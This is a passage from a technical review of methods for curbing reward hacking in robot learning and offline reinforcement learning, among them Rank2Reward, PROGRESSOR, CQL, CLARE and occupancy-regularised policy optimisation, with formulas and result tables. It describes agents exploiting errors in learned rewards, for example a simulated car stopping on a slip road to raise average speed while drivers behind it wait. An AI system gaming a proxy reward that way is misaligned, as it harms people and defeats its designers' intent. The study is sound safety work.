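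However, the network learns only from successful attempts, so it scores a robot's clumsy attempts too highly. Three methods reduce this error by lowering the reward on the robot's own frames. They all start from the same kind of video but use different rules to lower the reward.

### Rank2Reward: multiplying progress by a density ratio

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, train a network u to predict which of two frames from the same video came later. The predicted probability that frame i came after frame j is

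exp u(s_i) / (exp u(s_i) + exp u(s_j)).

Setting u to 0 at the start of the task turns this into a measure of progress,

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^{−u(s)}),

which begins at 0.5 and approaches 1.

After training on 20 demonstrations in a two-dimensional maze, the network gave high scores to some regions that the expert had never visited. An agent that only followed higher scores would therefore not necessarily reach the goal.

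Yang and colleagues therefore subtract α times the KL divergence between the policy's visited states and the expert's. As in VICE, a discriminator D supplies the ratio between the two densities, D/(1 − D), and the reward is

r(s) = log p(s) + α log(D(s) / (1 − D(s))),

the logarithm of progress times the density ratio to the power α. The second term can easily outweigh the first, since log p rises only from −0.69 to 0 over the whole task, while with α = 1 a tenfold rise in visits to a state costs 2.3. In the maze, the discriminator learned to score the unvisited regions low, and the combined reward then followed the expert's route.

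The main experiments used eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles objects on a table. Rank2Reward clearly beat its baselines, which included GAIL and VICE, on hammering, opening a drawer, pressing a button and assembly. ROT, which matches whole trajectories to the expert's, did better than Rank2Reward on pushing and opening a door. Yang and colleagues list the ranking network without the discriminator among their comparisons but never mention it when discussing the results. The maze is therefore the paper's clearest evidence that the penalty corrects overrated states.

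Rank2Reward also trained a real arm on six tasks and compared the results with GAIL. Rank2Reward learned to open a drawer, push an object around an obstacle and draw, while GAIL failed at all three. In a sweeping task, GAIL left 60 per cent of the objects on the table and Rank2Reward left none. Even the harder tasks took under two hours of practice. Both methods penalise visited states, so these results show the value of the progress term but give little evidence about the penalty. Rank2Reward's discriminator also remained sensitive to changes in the background, the kind of irrelevant feature that caused problems for GAIL.

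### PROGRESSOR: shrinking the estimate

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, use one progress model for all tasks and no separate discriminator. The model receives an initial frame i, a current frame j and a goal frame g from a video. Its training label is the current frame's position between the other two,

δ = |j − i| / |g − i|.

The output is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reward is μ − 0.4H, where H is the distribution's entropy. This reward is already somewhat pessimistic, because doubling σ adds 0.69 to the entropy and lowers the reward by 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance from start to goal.

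During reinforcement learning, the model also trains on the robot's own frames. For these, the target mean is βμ, the current estimate multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. Ayalew and colleagues call this push-back and set β to 0.9. If the model scores a frame 0.8, the first target is 0.72. If training reaches each target, the next is 0.648, and the score after ten rounds is about 0.28. The rule is the same for good and bad attempts. It preserves the order of the robot's frames if they all receive the same number of updates, but it shrinks the differences between them, so the reward gives less guidance.

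What limits the decline is that the model keeps training on expert frames with their original labels. A short calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a frame has the expert label δ and appears w times in the robot's data for every time it appears in the expert's. Suppose also that training draws equally on both sources and that the network can score each frame independently. Expert training then pulls μ towards δ in proportion to μ − δ, and push-back pulls it down in proportion to w(1 − β)μ. The two balance at

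μ = δ / (1 + (1 − β)w).

For a frame that both models would score 0.8 from the videos alone, this gives the following scores, with Rank2Reward's taken before the logarithm:

| Robot visits per expert visit | Rank2Reward, α = 1 | PROGRESSOR, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.0016 | 0.016 |

Rank2Reward gives extra reward for expert frames that the robot rarely visits, whereas PROGRESSOR can only lower a score. PROGRESSOR's penalty is much smaller than Rank2Reward's at moderate ratios. The exploit and the unfamiliar success in the opening section both have the ratio shown in the last row, where each method removes nearly all the reward. If a frame never appears in the expert data, only its resemblance to frames that do can keep its PROGRESSOR score from falling.

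Ayalew and colleagues tested PROGRESSOR on six Meta-World tasks, with 100 expert videos per task and five runs per method. On opening a drawer and hammering, it overtook the baselines, which included GAIL and Rank2Reward, within a tenth of the training budget. It also did well on opening a door and inserting a peg, where almost all the other methods failed.

Removing the push-back penalty lowered performance on several tasks, especially opening a door and hammering. Without it, the progress model still beat every baseline on two easier tasks: opening a drawer and "reach", in which the arm only has to move to a target position. The penalty therefore accounts for only part of PROGRESSOR's advantage.

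On "reach", push-back seems to have hurt performance. The policy performed best after a tenth of the training steps, and its true reward then declined. The decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back kept penalising the robot after its behaviour had come to resemble the expert's. This fits the calculation above, in which a perfect imitation still loses about 9 per cent of its score, and a successful state that the robot visits much more often than the expert loses far more.

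A separate test of different values of β is hard to interpret. It used one task and one random seed, and the paper labels the version without push-back as β = 0, although under its own formula β = 1 leaves the estimate unchanged and β = 0 pushes it to zero. In the published version, Ayalew and colleagues suggest changing β during training, which might help on tasks like "reach".

They did not test push-back on a real robot. Their hardware experiments used a fixed progress model to weight the examples in a set of demonstrations, half of which were failures, and the policies learned from that set alone.

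### ProgAgent: pulling the estimate towards zero

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses the same kind of progress model for an agent that must learn several tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. On the robot's own frames, the training loss pulls the model's output towards a fixed normal distribution with mean zero and a high variance, σ_prior². Here β is the weight of this loss, so setting β = 0 does switch the penalty off.

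Under the same assumptions as before, the estimate settles at

μ = δ / (1 + βwσ² / σ_prior²).

This has the same form as the result for PROGRESSOR, with βσ²/σ_prior² in place of 1 − β. A higher prior variance weakens the pull on the mean. The size of the penalty depends on these settings, so the target of zero is not necessarily harsher than a 10 per cent reduction. The penalty still falls equally on good and bad attempts.

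The larger difference lies in how the agent earns the reward. PROGRESSOR pays for the level of progress, so a robot that finds an overrated pose collects its score again at every step. ProgAgent pays for changes in progress:

r_t = γμ_t − μ_{t−1}.

With γ = 0.99, a robot holding a pose that scores 0.8 receives a reward of −0.008 per step. Tan and colleagues cite a theorem that rewards of this form do not change which policy is optimal, but the theorem assumes that the progress function is fixed and that its reward is added to a true reward. ProgAgent's policy trains on the learned reward alone, and push-back keeps changing the progress function, so the theorem does not guarantee that the robot learns the intended task.

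The experiments covered three simulated tasks from a benchmark called ContinualBench. The success rates after training were:

| Method | Press button | Open door | Close window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank2Reward | 43.1% | 54.8% | 61.7% |
| GAIL | 48.9% | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| Retraining on all past data | 75.3% | 72.8% | 71.9% |
| Online Agent, a continual-learning method | 98.5% | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| ProgAgent | 98.8% | 73.5% | 72.6% |

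ProgAgent's lead over the best alternative on each task is under one percentage point. Its larger lead over Rank2Reward and GAIL cannot be attributed to the reward alone, because ProgAgent also replays experience from earlier tasks and protects the network weights that matter for them. PROGRESSOR is not among the baselines, so the comparison does not show whether its push-back rule works better than ProgAgent's.

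Tan and colleagues report that removing push-back substantially lowered success on the window task and average performance across the tasks, though they give these results only as a chart. They attribute the drop to falsely high scores in unexplored states. Another chart shows progress estimates rising during successful episodes and staying low in a failed one, but this is weak evidence because the accompanying text describes what the curves are "expected" to show. The abstract mentions trials on a real robot, but all the reported experiments are simulated.

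### The missing measurement

None of the three papers measured how often the penalty wrongly lowered the scores of successful attempts. Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR evaluated the resulting policies, whose performance reflects both the benefit of suppressing exploits and the harm of suppressing successes. The decline on "reach" is the closest evidence of such false negatives, but reading it that way depends on an explanation that Ayalew and colleagues did not test.

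A direct test would be easy in Meta-World, where the simulator can check whether an attempt succeeded. Researchers could record the scores of successful frames throughout training, or remove successful episodes from the push-back data with oracle filtering. If "reach" stopped declining after the filtering, the penalty on successes probably caused the decline.

It is also unclear whether progress rewards need such a penalty. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict the signed distance in time between two frames of an expert video. Pairs of frames in reverse order get negative labels, so the model learns to recognise lost progress without any data from the robot. The model then stays fixed, and the reward at each step is its predicted distance between one frame and the next, so standing still should earn about zero. With 100 videos per task, the method reached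 nearly perfect success on nine of ten Meta-World tasks after 200,000 steps on each, and outperformed PROGRESSOR and Rank2Reward on nine of the ten.

TimeRewarder's result shows that a fixed progress model can work well on unfamiliar frames when its training includes some form of negative example. It does not show that a fixed progress reward is safe on its own, because TimeRewarder also adds a reward for true success, which reduces the incentive to exploit the progress model.

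### The case for real failures

Reversed videos cannot show a robot spilling nuts or knocking over a bowl. In *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue that reliable reward models for robots need data from real failures. Robot datasets contain few failures because they are expensive or dangerous to collect, and developers who train policies by imitation usually filter them out.

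They tested three reward models on attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people run policies on real robots and score each attempt from 0 to 100. One model was trained on altered versions of successful videos, one was GPT-5 prompted to estimate progress, and one was a vision-language model trained on automatically generated progress labels. On picking up and placing objects, the models ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as people 72 to 77 per cent of the time. On tool use, agreement fell to between 52 and 62 per cent, where chance is 50. In one of their own videos, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but hit the bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models gave the attempt high rewards.

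Tian and colleagues then added examples of failures to GPT-5's prompt, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference, but adding videos raised accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, the model improved by about 10 per cent, but only when the examples also included a reward for each moment of the failed attempt. To get these rewards, the researchers sampled ten sets of scores from the model for each pair of attempts and kept one that agreed with the human preference.

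The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. The researchers also did not train a policy on the improved rewards, so the experiment measures overrating on recorded attempts, not whether a policy could learn to exploit the reward's errors.

Tian and colleagues also answer the objection that a measure of uncertainty could replace failure data. Without failures to check, designers cannot tell how often a model mistakes failure for success. Push-back has the same limitation. The paper's main request, a modest one, is that laboratories stop discarding the failures that already occur in routine work.

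### RoboReward: negatives made from successful videos

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, make labelled negatives from existing successes in two ways:

- **Changing the instruction.** A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction, but only partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". This extends the fake conditioning of Żołna and colleagues to near misses.
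- **Cutting the video short.** The instruction stays the same, but the clip ends before the robot has finished.

Each example receives a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A vision-language model then rejects examples whose score does not fit. The training set of about 45,000 examples also includes real successes and failures from RoboArena.

To test the made-up negatives, Lee and colleagues retrained their 4-billion-parameter model without them. The average error on the five-point scale was:

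| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No made-up negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, all from one type of robot, are too narrow for a general reward model. That is plausible, but the evidence that training on made-up negatives helps with real failures on other robots is indirect. Such training brought no improvement on RoboArena's naturally occurring attempts, and most of the benchmark's other negatives come from the same procedure as the training negatives, although people checked their labels.

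The stronger evidence comes from training a real arm. An 8-billion-parameter version of the model scored the end of each episode and stayed fixed throughout. The success rates over 20 trials were:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Human labels | 75% | 90% |

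Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, once gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. So a reward model can give a successful attempt a low score even without a penalty on visited states. RoboReward made few enough of these errors that the policy improved substantially, but human labels still worked better on both tasks.

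Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found in *ROBOMETER* that RoboReward can still be exploited. They trained a robot to put a bowl on a table using RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter version, which often gave the highest score to attempts with the wrong object and so reinforced the mistake. The robot's success rate rose from 20 to 55 per cent with RoboReward, and to 85 per cent with their own reward model, Robometer.

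Robometer learns from real failures without needing a progress score for each one. It trains on pairs of attempts at the same instruction, one successful and one failed, and predicts which is better. It also trains on reversed videos and mismatched instructions, so an ablation can show what the real failures add. Liang and colleagues measured how well the model ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding failed attempts raised the score from 0.54 to 0.64 on scenes and robots outside the training data, and from 0.74 to 0.92 in a simulated benchmark.

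These gains support Tian and colleagues' argument more directly than their own experiment with prompts, because the gains come from training. The bowl experiment doesn't isolate one cause, since Robometer also had far more training data than RoboReward and gave a reward at every frame. Its training run lasted only about 45 minutes, and a longer one might have exposed more errors in the reward model.

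## Conservative values and rewards learned from fixed data: CQL, COMs and CLARE

A robot that practises with a learned reward keeps producing new states, which its designers can use to correct the reward. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, such as hospital records, driving logs or past laboratory measurements. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compares this to the position of an economist, who receives a fixed log and cannot change how people made the choices in it. An offline agent must still pick a good policy, but it cannot test its guesses, so it cannot correct an overestimate through experience.

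### How an overestimate survives

Many offline methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ E_π[Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is an action that the current policy would choose there. The dataset contains s′ but may not contain a′. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this matters. The policy learns to choose actions with high values, so it drifts towards unlogged actions that the network overrates, and those values then enter the targets for earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an error of 3 raises the target one step earlier by 2.97, and can still add about 1.1 a hundred steps earlier. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get a poor result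 and lower its estimate.

The recorded rewards in these experiments were correct, so the policy was exploiting errors in the value function rather than in a learned reward, but the damage was just as serious. D4RL, a benchmark for offline learning, scores simulated robots on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On three sets of expert data, soft actor-critic, an algorithm with no safeguards for offline learning, scored between −1.9 and 0.7, while behavioural cloning scored above 100 on all three.

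### Lowering the values of unlogged actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds a regulariser to the usual squared error:

α E_s[ log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − E_data[Q(s, a)] ] + ½ E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it mainly lowers the highest action values. The term after it raises the values of actions in the data, and α sets the strength of both effects.

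Suppose a state has two actions, a logged one with value 2 and an unlogged one with value 5. The regulariser, before multiplying by α, is

log(e² + e⁵) − 2 = 5.05 − 2 = 3.05.

The log-sum-exp pushes the unlogged action's value down with a weight of 0.95 and the logged action's value down with a weight of 0.05. The second term pushes the logged value up with a weight of 1, for a net upward push of 0.95. A gradient step on the regulariser therefore lowers the unlogged value and raises the logged value by the same amount. If the two values swap, the regulariser and the push on each value both fall to 0.05. The squared error keeps the logged value near its target. Only the network's tendency to give similar actions similar values keeps the unlogged value up.

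The step would be the same if the unlogged action really were worth 5. CQL can't distinguish an untried good action from an overrated bad one, just as a discriminator can't distinguish an unfamiliar success from an exploit.

### What the lower bound guarantees

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the average Q over the policy's own actions is no higher than the policy's true value at any state in the dataset. The estimate falls below the true value because each state adds a charge of

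α Σ_a π(a|s) ( π(a|s) / π_data(a|s) − 1 ),

where π_data(a|s) is the share of action a in the data at state s. The charges add up, with discounting, along the policy's future path. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the sum as the Pearson χ² divergence, which is zero only when the policy chooses actions exactly as the data do. If the data contain action A nine times in ten and action B once, a policy that copies those proportions pays nothing. One that chooses each action half the time pays 1.78α, and one that chooses B nine times in ten pays 7.11α. The charge doesn't depend on which action is better.

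The guarantee covers the policy's average value and not the value of each action, because the term that raises the estimated values of logged actions can make some of them too high. Dropping that term gives a bound on every action but makes the estimates much more pessimistic. α must be larger where the data are sparse. The proof also assumes that every action appears at least occasionally in the data at each state, so strictly it does not cover the two-action example above. A policy that is still training must change slowly, so Kumar and colleagues gave it a much lower learning rate than the value function. They extended the proof to linear models and some neural networks, but not to deep networks in general.

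They therefore checked the bound by experiment. The table shows the predicted value minus the true value for a simulated hopping robot. A common safeguard is to take the lowest estimate from several value networks:

| Source of the data | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |
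| Mixture of policies | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |

Only CQL, with or without the raising term, gave estimates that stayed below the true value on all three datasets. Even the lowest estimate from an ensemble of 20 networks was too high by thousands, so pessimism based on an ensemble can fail badly when the networks' errors feed back into their own targets.

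On data from a single policy, CQL was about as good as the best earlier methods. Its advantage was greatest on data from a mix of policies. On combined random and expert data, it scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5 on three robots, while the best alternatives scored 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. In the largest simulated maze, where the agent had to join parts of different recorded routes, CQL scored about 15 on each of the two datasets and the earlier methods all scored 0. So a conservative policy can do better than any single episode in its data if the episodes together contain the behaviour it needs.

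### Climbing the learned function to find its errors: COMs

The conservative objective models (COMs) of Trabucco and colleagues, whose loss appears in the opening section, apply the same idea to a single decision with no future steps. The "policy" is just an optimiser that searches for a good design. Training repeats two steps:

1. Start from a design in the dataset and climb the learned function for 50 gradient steps.
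2. Lower the function at the point reached, raise it at the original design, and fit the measured scores.

After training, the optimiser starts from the best known design and climbs for 50 steps, as in training, which keeps the search within the region where training has lowered the function. The algorithm also adjusts α automatically, so that the average prediction at the points it reaches exceeds the average on the data by no more than a set amount.

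The tests covered seven design problems, with 128 proposals per method and eight trials. Judged by the best of the 128, COMs was at or near the top on four problems. Its normalised average was 0.985, against 0.852 for an ensemble and 0.750 for an ordinary model with no conservative term. But the best of 128 can look good even if most of the proposals are useless. The median proposal shows more clearly what the penalty did:

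| Design problem | Best design in the data | Ordinary model, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| DNA that increases ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Body of a dog-like robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

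On the three robot problems, the ordinary model's typical proposal was far worse than a design already in the data, and the penalty prevented much of that loss. On the protein-binding and superconductor problems, the ordinary model did better, so the penalty seems to have prevented real improvements. The seventh problem, a fluorescent protein, provides little evidence either way because the best proposals from eight of the ten methods scored almost the same.

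Trabucco and colleagues also varied the number of climbing steps. With the ordinary model, the true score rose at first and then fell, the pattern that Gao and colleagues found in language models. COMs kept its score as the steps increased. This matters offline, where designers can't test new designs and so have no reliable way to know when to stop climbing.

### A conservative reward from demonstrations: CLARE

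CQL and COMs both start from recorded rewards or measured scores. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, had neither, so they inferred a reward from expert demonstrations and a second dataset of lower or mixed quality. Their method first trains a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The policy then practises inside this learned simulator, while the reward model minimises

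E_sim[r] − E_expert[r] − E_data[β(s, a) r(s, a)] + ψ(r).

(The full loss has an extra factor, which equals 1 with the weights used in the experiments.) The first term lowers the reward on states the policy visits in the simulator, much as GAIL would. The second raises it on the demonstrations, and ψ(r) keeps the rewards small.

The weight β depends on how uncertain the dynamics model is about each recorded pair of state and action. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold u, an expert pair gets a negative β that exactly cancels its contribution to the second term. The weight this frees is spread evenly over all the pairs below the threshold, expert or not. Suppose there are 10,000 expert pairs and 10,000 others, with 8,000 of each below the threshold. The 2,000 uncertain expert pairs lose their weight, which is a fifth of the expert total. Half of it goes to the remaining expert pairs and half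 to the others, so the target for the policy becomes 90 per cent expert behaviour and 10 per cent other behaviour.

CLARE stops raising the reward for parts of the demonstrations that the simulator predicts badly, even though the expert succeeded there. This is a reasonable precaution when the policy trains in that simulator, but it can also discard correct information about success.

Yue and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with 10,000 recorded pairs in each dataset and seven runs. The scores below are raw returns:

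| Robot | Expert | CLARE, expert data only | Medium policy | CLARE, half expert and half medium | CLARE, half expert and half random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 3,496 | 3,613 | 2,874 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 1,423 | 2,135 | 1,892 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 3,969 | 3,879 | 1,960 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 4,668 | 4,889 | 1,114 |

CLARE had the highest score of six methods on 11 of the 12 datasets. Behavioural cloning, one of the other methods, reached only 242 on Half-Cheetah with expert data. But CLARE still scored well below the expert on three of the four robots. When half the data came from an expert and half from a medium policy, it scored close to the medium policy on every robot except Hopper. In a separate test with larger datasets of up to 100,000 pairs, it reached expert performance.

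One baseline combined an ordinary inferred reward with a conservative value method related to CQL. It never scored above 114 on any dataset. Conservative values protect against gaps in the data, but they are calculated from the given reward, so they may not help if that reward is wrong and keeps changing. One baseline isn't enough to confirm this explanation, since the low scores could also come from how the two parts were combined.

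Yue and colleagues found that a stricter threshold u improved performance with expert data, though the effect varied between tasks and u had to be tuned. After learning the reward offline, they also used it to train a new agent in the real environment. That agent learned well, and more steadily than one trained on the true reward. They attribute this steadiness to the learned reward's penalty on risky states.

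### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

That last test is more informative than it may seem, because an offline policy can do well even if its reward is nonsense. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents, using five offline algorithms on 15 datasets from D4RL and 15 from Meta-World. The table gives some of the D4RL scores, averaged over ten runs. ATAC is an algorithm with a proof that its value estimates are pessimistic:

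| Data | Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, varied policies | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Walker2d, partly trained policy | CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Half-Cheetah, partly trained policy | CQL | 57.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |

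In the first row, the policy that produced the data scored 44.3 and behavioural cloning scored 53.3. ATAC scored roughly twice as high as the policy that produced the data when trained with a reward that penalised the robot for hopping forward.

The explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so long recordings show a robot that stays upright, and in this dataset they also have the highest true reward. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to any path that leaves the data. If that value is −200 and γ = 0.99, a robot that stays within the data forever does better, because even the worst possible reward of −1 at every step gives a discounted total of −100. The robot can stay within the data for long only if it keeps hopping.

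Li and colleagues proved that this works if the data cover what the best policy does, the algorithm is pessimistic enough, and the data have a "positive bias", meaning that policies which stay within the data over the long term also earn high true reward. Half-Cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, and wrong rewards mostly gave no better results there than imitation. The varied Hopper data contain more ways to stay upright, and the algorithm needed the true reward to choose between them. When the researchers used wrong rewards, they also removed the final falling step from the Hopper and Walker2d data, because otherwise the algorithm would have treated falling as familiar.

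The Meta-World results depended on a similar choice. Li and colleagues ended each successful episode with a marker that made the goal state last forever, while failures timed out after 500 steps. ATAC and a related algorithm, trained with wrong rewards, then usually matched or beat behavioural cloning. In the original benchmark, all episodes have the same length and this bias is generally absent.

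CQL was much less reliable than ATAC. With wrong rewards, it failed on almost all the Walker2d data, and Li and colleagues did not prove their result for it. They chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and type of reward by comparing true scores, which a designer with only a wrong reward couldn't do. The table therefore probably overstates how strong the effect would be in practice.

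The result is partly reassuring about reward hacking, because a policy that has to stay within good data has little opportunity to exploit a wrong reward. But this protection comes from the data, so it disappears or reverses when the data are bad. Li and colleagues warn that an offline policy may reproduce social biases in its dataset, and that relabelling the data with a better reward may not remove them.

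The result also means that a high offline score is weak evidence that a learned reward is good. Li and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control. They estimate a dataset's bias as the best possible return divided by the gap between that return and the worst result with a wrong reward. If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give a bias of 100/8.5, or about 12, for the data from the partly trained Hopper policy and 100/51.9, or about 2, for the varied data. Almost any reward would score well on the partly trained policy's data, while a learned reward would need to be much better than chance to do so on the varied data.

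The fixed labels in the ORIL experiments were close to such a control. On Stack Banana, policies trained with them achieved more than two thirds of the return obtained with the true reward, so much of the performance did not depend on recognising new successes. On Slide they achieved less than a fifth, so the result of ORIL's learned reward is more convincing on that task.

### Relaxing the penalty when the agent can practise again

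A policy that stays within its data can recombine what it finds there, as CQL did in the maze, but it can't discover much else. CQL also penalises good actions more heavily when they are rare in the data. By its formula, the penalty for always taking the expert's action is α if that action makes up half the data at a state, and 9α if it makes up a tenth. Similarly, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that on mixtures of random and expert data, CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. The paper proposes an explicit tolerance for how far the policy may depart from the data, which designers can raise to allow more improvement or lower for more caution.

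The case for caution weakens if online training follows, because the agent can then test its estimates. CQL's penalty also shrinks if the new episodes are added to the data. Once the current policy's actions make up a fraction f of the data at a state, the penalty there can't exceed α(1/f − 1). That limit is 9α when a tenth of the data come from the policy, and α when half do. In VICE, by contrast, frequent visits lower a state's reward. Each new episode in CQL comes with its actual reward, so the data correct the value estimate as well as reducing the penalty. If the reward is itself a learned model, new episodes reduce the penalty without correcting the model's errors, and this could bring reward hacking back.

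If the agent has not yet succeeded, waiting for the penalty to shrink may take too long. One alternative is to use a milder penalty from the start. VPACE's cap on values left room to explore where a penalty on unfamiliar actions had produced no successes. The clipped bonus of Tsao and colleagues also limits pessimism, but it did no better than GAIL for an agent trained from scratch, so even a limited penalty may be too much before the first success. Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train conservatively on stored preferences before adapting a model online, and some keep the model near a reference policy throughout.

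## Penalising distance from a trusted policy's states

The usual KL penalty keeps a policy near its reference policy by comparing the actions the two would choose. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, later revised) argues that developers should compare the states the two policies reach instead. Its method leaves the reward function unchanged and, during training, penalises the policy for visiting states that the reference policy seldom visits.

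### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

A definition of reward hacking needs a test of whether the optimised reward was a reasonable proxy for the true reward. Optimising the negative of the true reward would also give terrible results, but nobody would call that hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require the proxy to have a correlation r above zero with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Given such a proxy, hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the reference policy, as described in the opening section.

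One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few computer-controlled cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but a controlled car can raise the average speed by stopping on the slip road. Motorway traffic then never has to slow down for merging cars, while the drivers behind the stopped car wait forever.

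The definition also covers learned rewards. If the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's states is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9. This condition does not limit the error in states that the reference policy never visits.

### The bound on true reward

From this definition, Laidlaw and colleagues derived a lower bound on how much true reward a trained policy gains over the reference policy:

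Δ_true / σ_true ≥ (1/r) [ Δ_proxy / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

Each Δ is the trained policy's average reward minus the reference policy's, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward over the reference policy's states and actions. The divergence χ² compares the two occupancy measures:

χ² = E_π[ ρ_π(s, a) / ρ_ref(s, a) − 1 ].

A state-action pair that makes up half of the trained policy's experience and a thousandth of the reference policy's adds about 250 to χ².

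The square root measures how much of the proxy gain could be fake. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². When a policy changes what it visits, the average of any quantity can rise by at most that quantity's standard deviation times √χ². The remainder alone can therefore add at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy, so the bound subtracts this amount and treats the rest of the gain as real improvement.

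Suppose a policy has raised the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations at a divergence of χ² = 1:

| Correlation r | Possible fake gain | Guaranteed change in true reward | Highest guarantee possible at χ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | +0.51 | +0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | −0.51 | +0.15 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the policy could be no better than the reference despite its proxy gain, and at 0.3 it could be half a standard deviation worse. The last column assumes the largest proxy gain possible at this divergence, which is one standard deviation.

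The training objective, derived from the bound, is to maximise proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²). The penalty is zero for a perfect proxy, where the correlation r is 1, and λ approaches σ_proxy as r falls towards 0.

### Why a small change in actions can be dangerous

When a car is on a cliff road, one turn towards the edge during a long drive hardly changes the distribution of actions, but it changes every state that follows. If the reference policy makes that turn once in 100,000 steps and the trained policy once in 1,000, the average KL divergence between their action distributions is only about 0.004 per step. But over a drive of 1,000 steps, the reference policy goes over the cliff 1 per cent of the time and the trained policy 63 per cent.

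A strong enough action penalty would prevent this, but it would also prevent most improvements. An early version of *Correlated Proxies* notes that a limit on action divergence must be 1 − γ times the limit on occupancy divergence to give the same guarantee, which makes it a hundred times smaller when γ = 0.99.

The later version proves the stronger result that, for any action divergence and any scaling of it, there is an environment in which some policy raises the penalised objective but lowers the true reward. The proof uses a good state that the reference policy leaves with probability 1 − γ per step. A policy that doubles this probability, from 1 to 2 per cent when γ = 0.99, spends a third less time in that state.

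Action and occupancy divergences are equal for a language model that gives one response to each prompt, because the prompts come from a fixed set and the response is the only action. For KL, they are also equal if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response. An agent whose actions have random consequences does not meet this condition.

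### Estimating the divergence during training

Nobody can list every state that a robot or simulator might reach, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of occupancy measures with a discriminator, as GAIL does. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), repeats four steps:

1. Collect episodes from the trained policy and from the reference policy.
2. Train a discriminator d to score the trained policy's state-action pairs high and the reference policy's low. At its optimum, d(s, a) = log(ρ_π / ρ_ref).
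3. Estimate χ² by averaging e^d − 1 over the trained policy's pairs.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²)(e^d − 1) from the proxy reward of each pair, and update the policy on the result.

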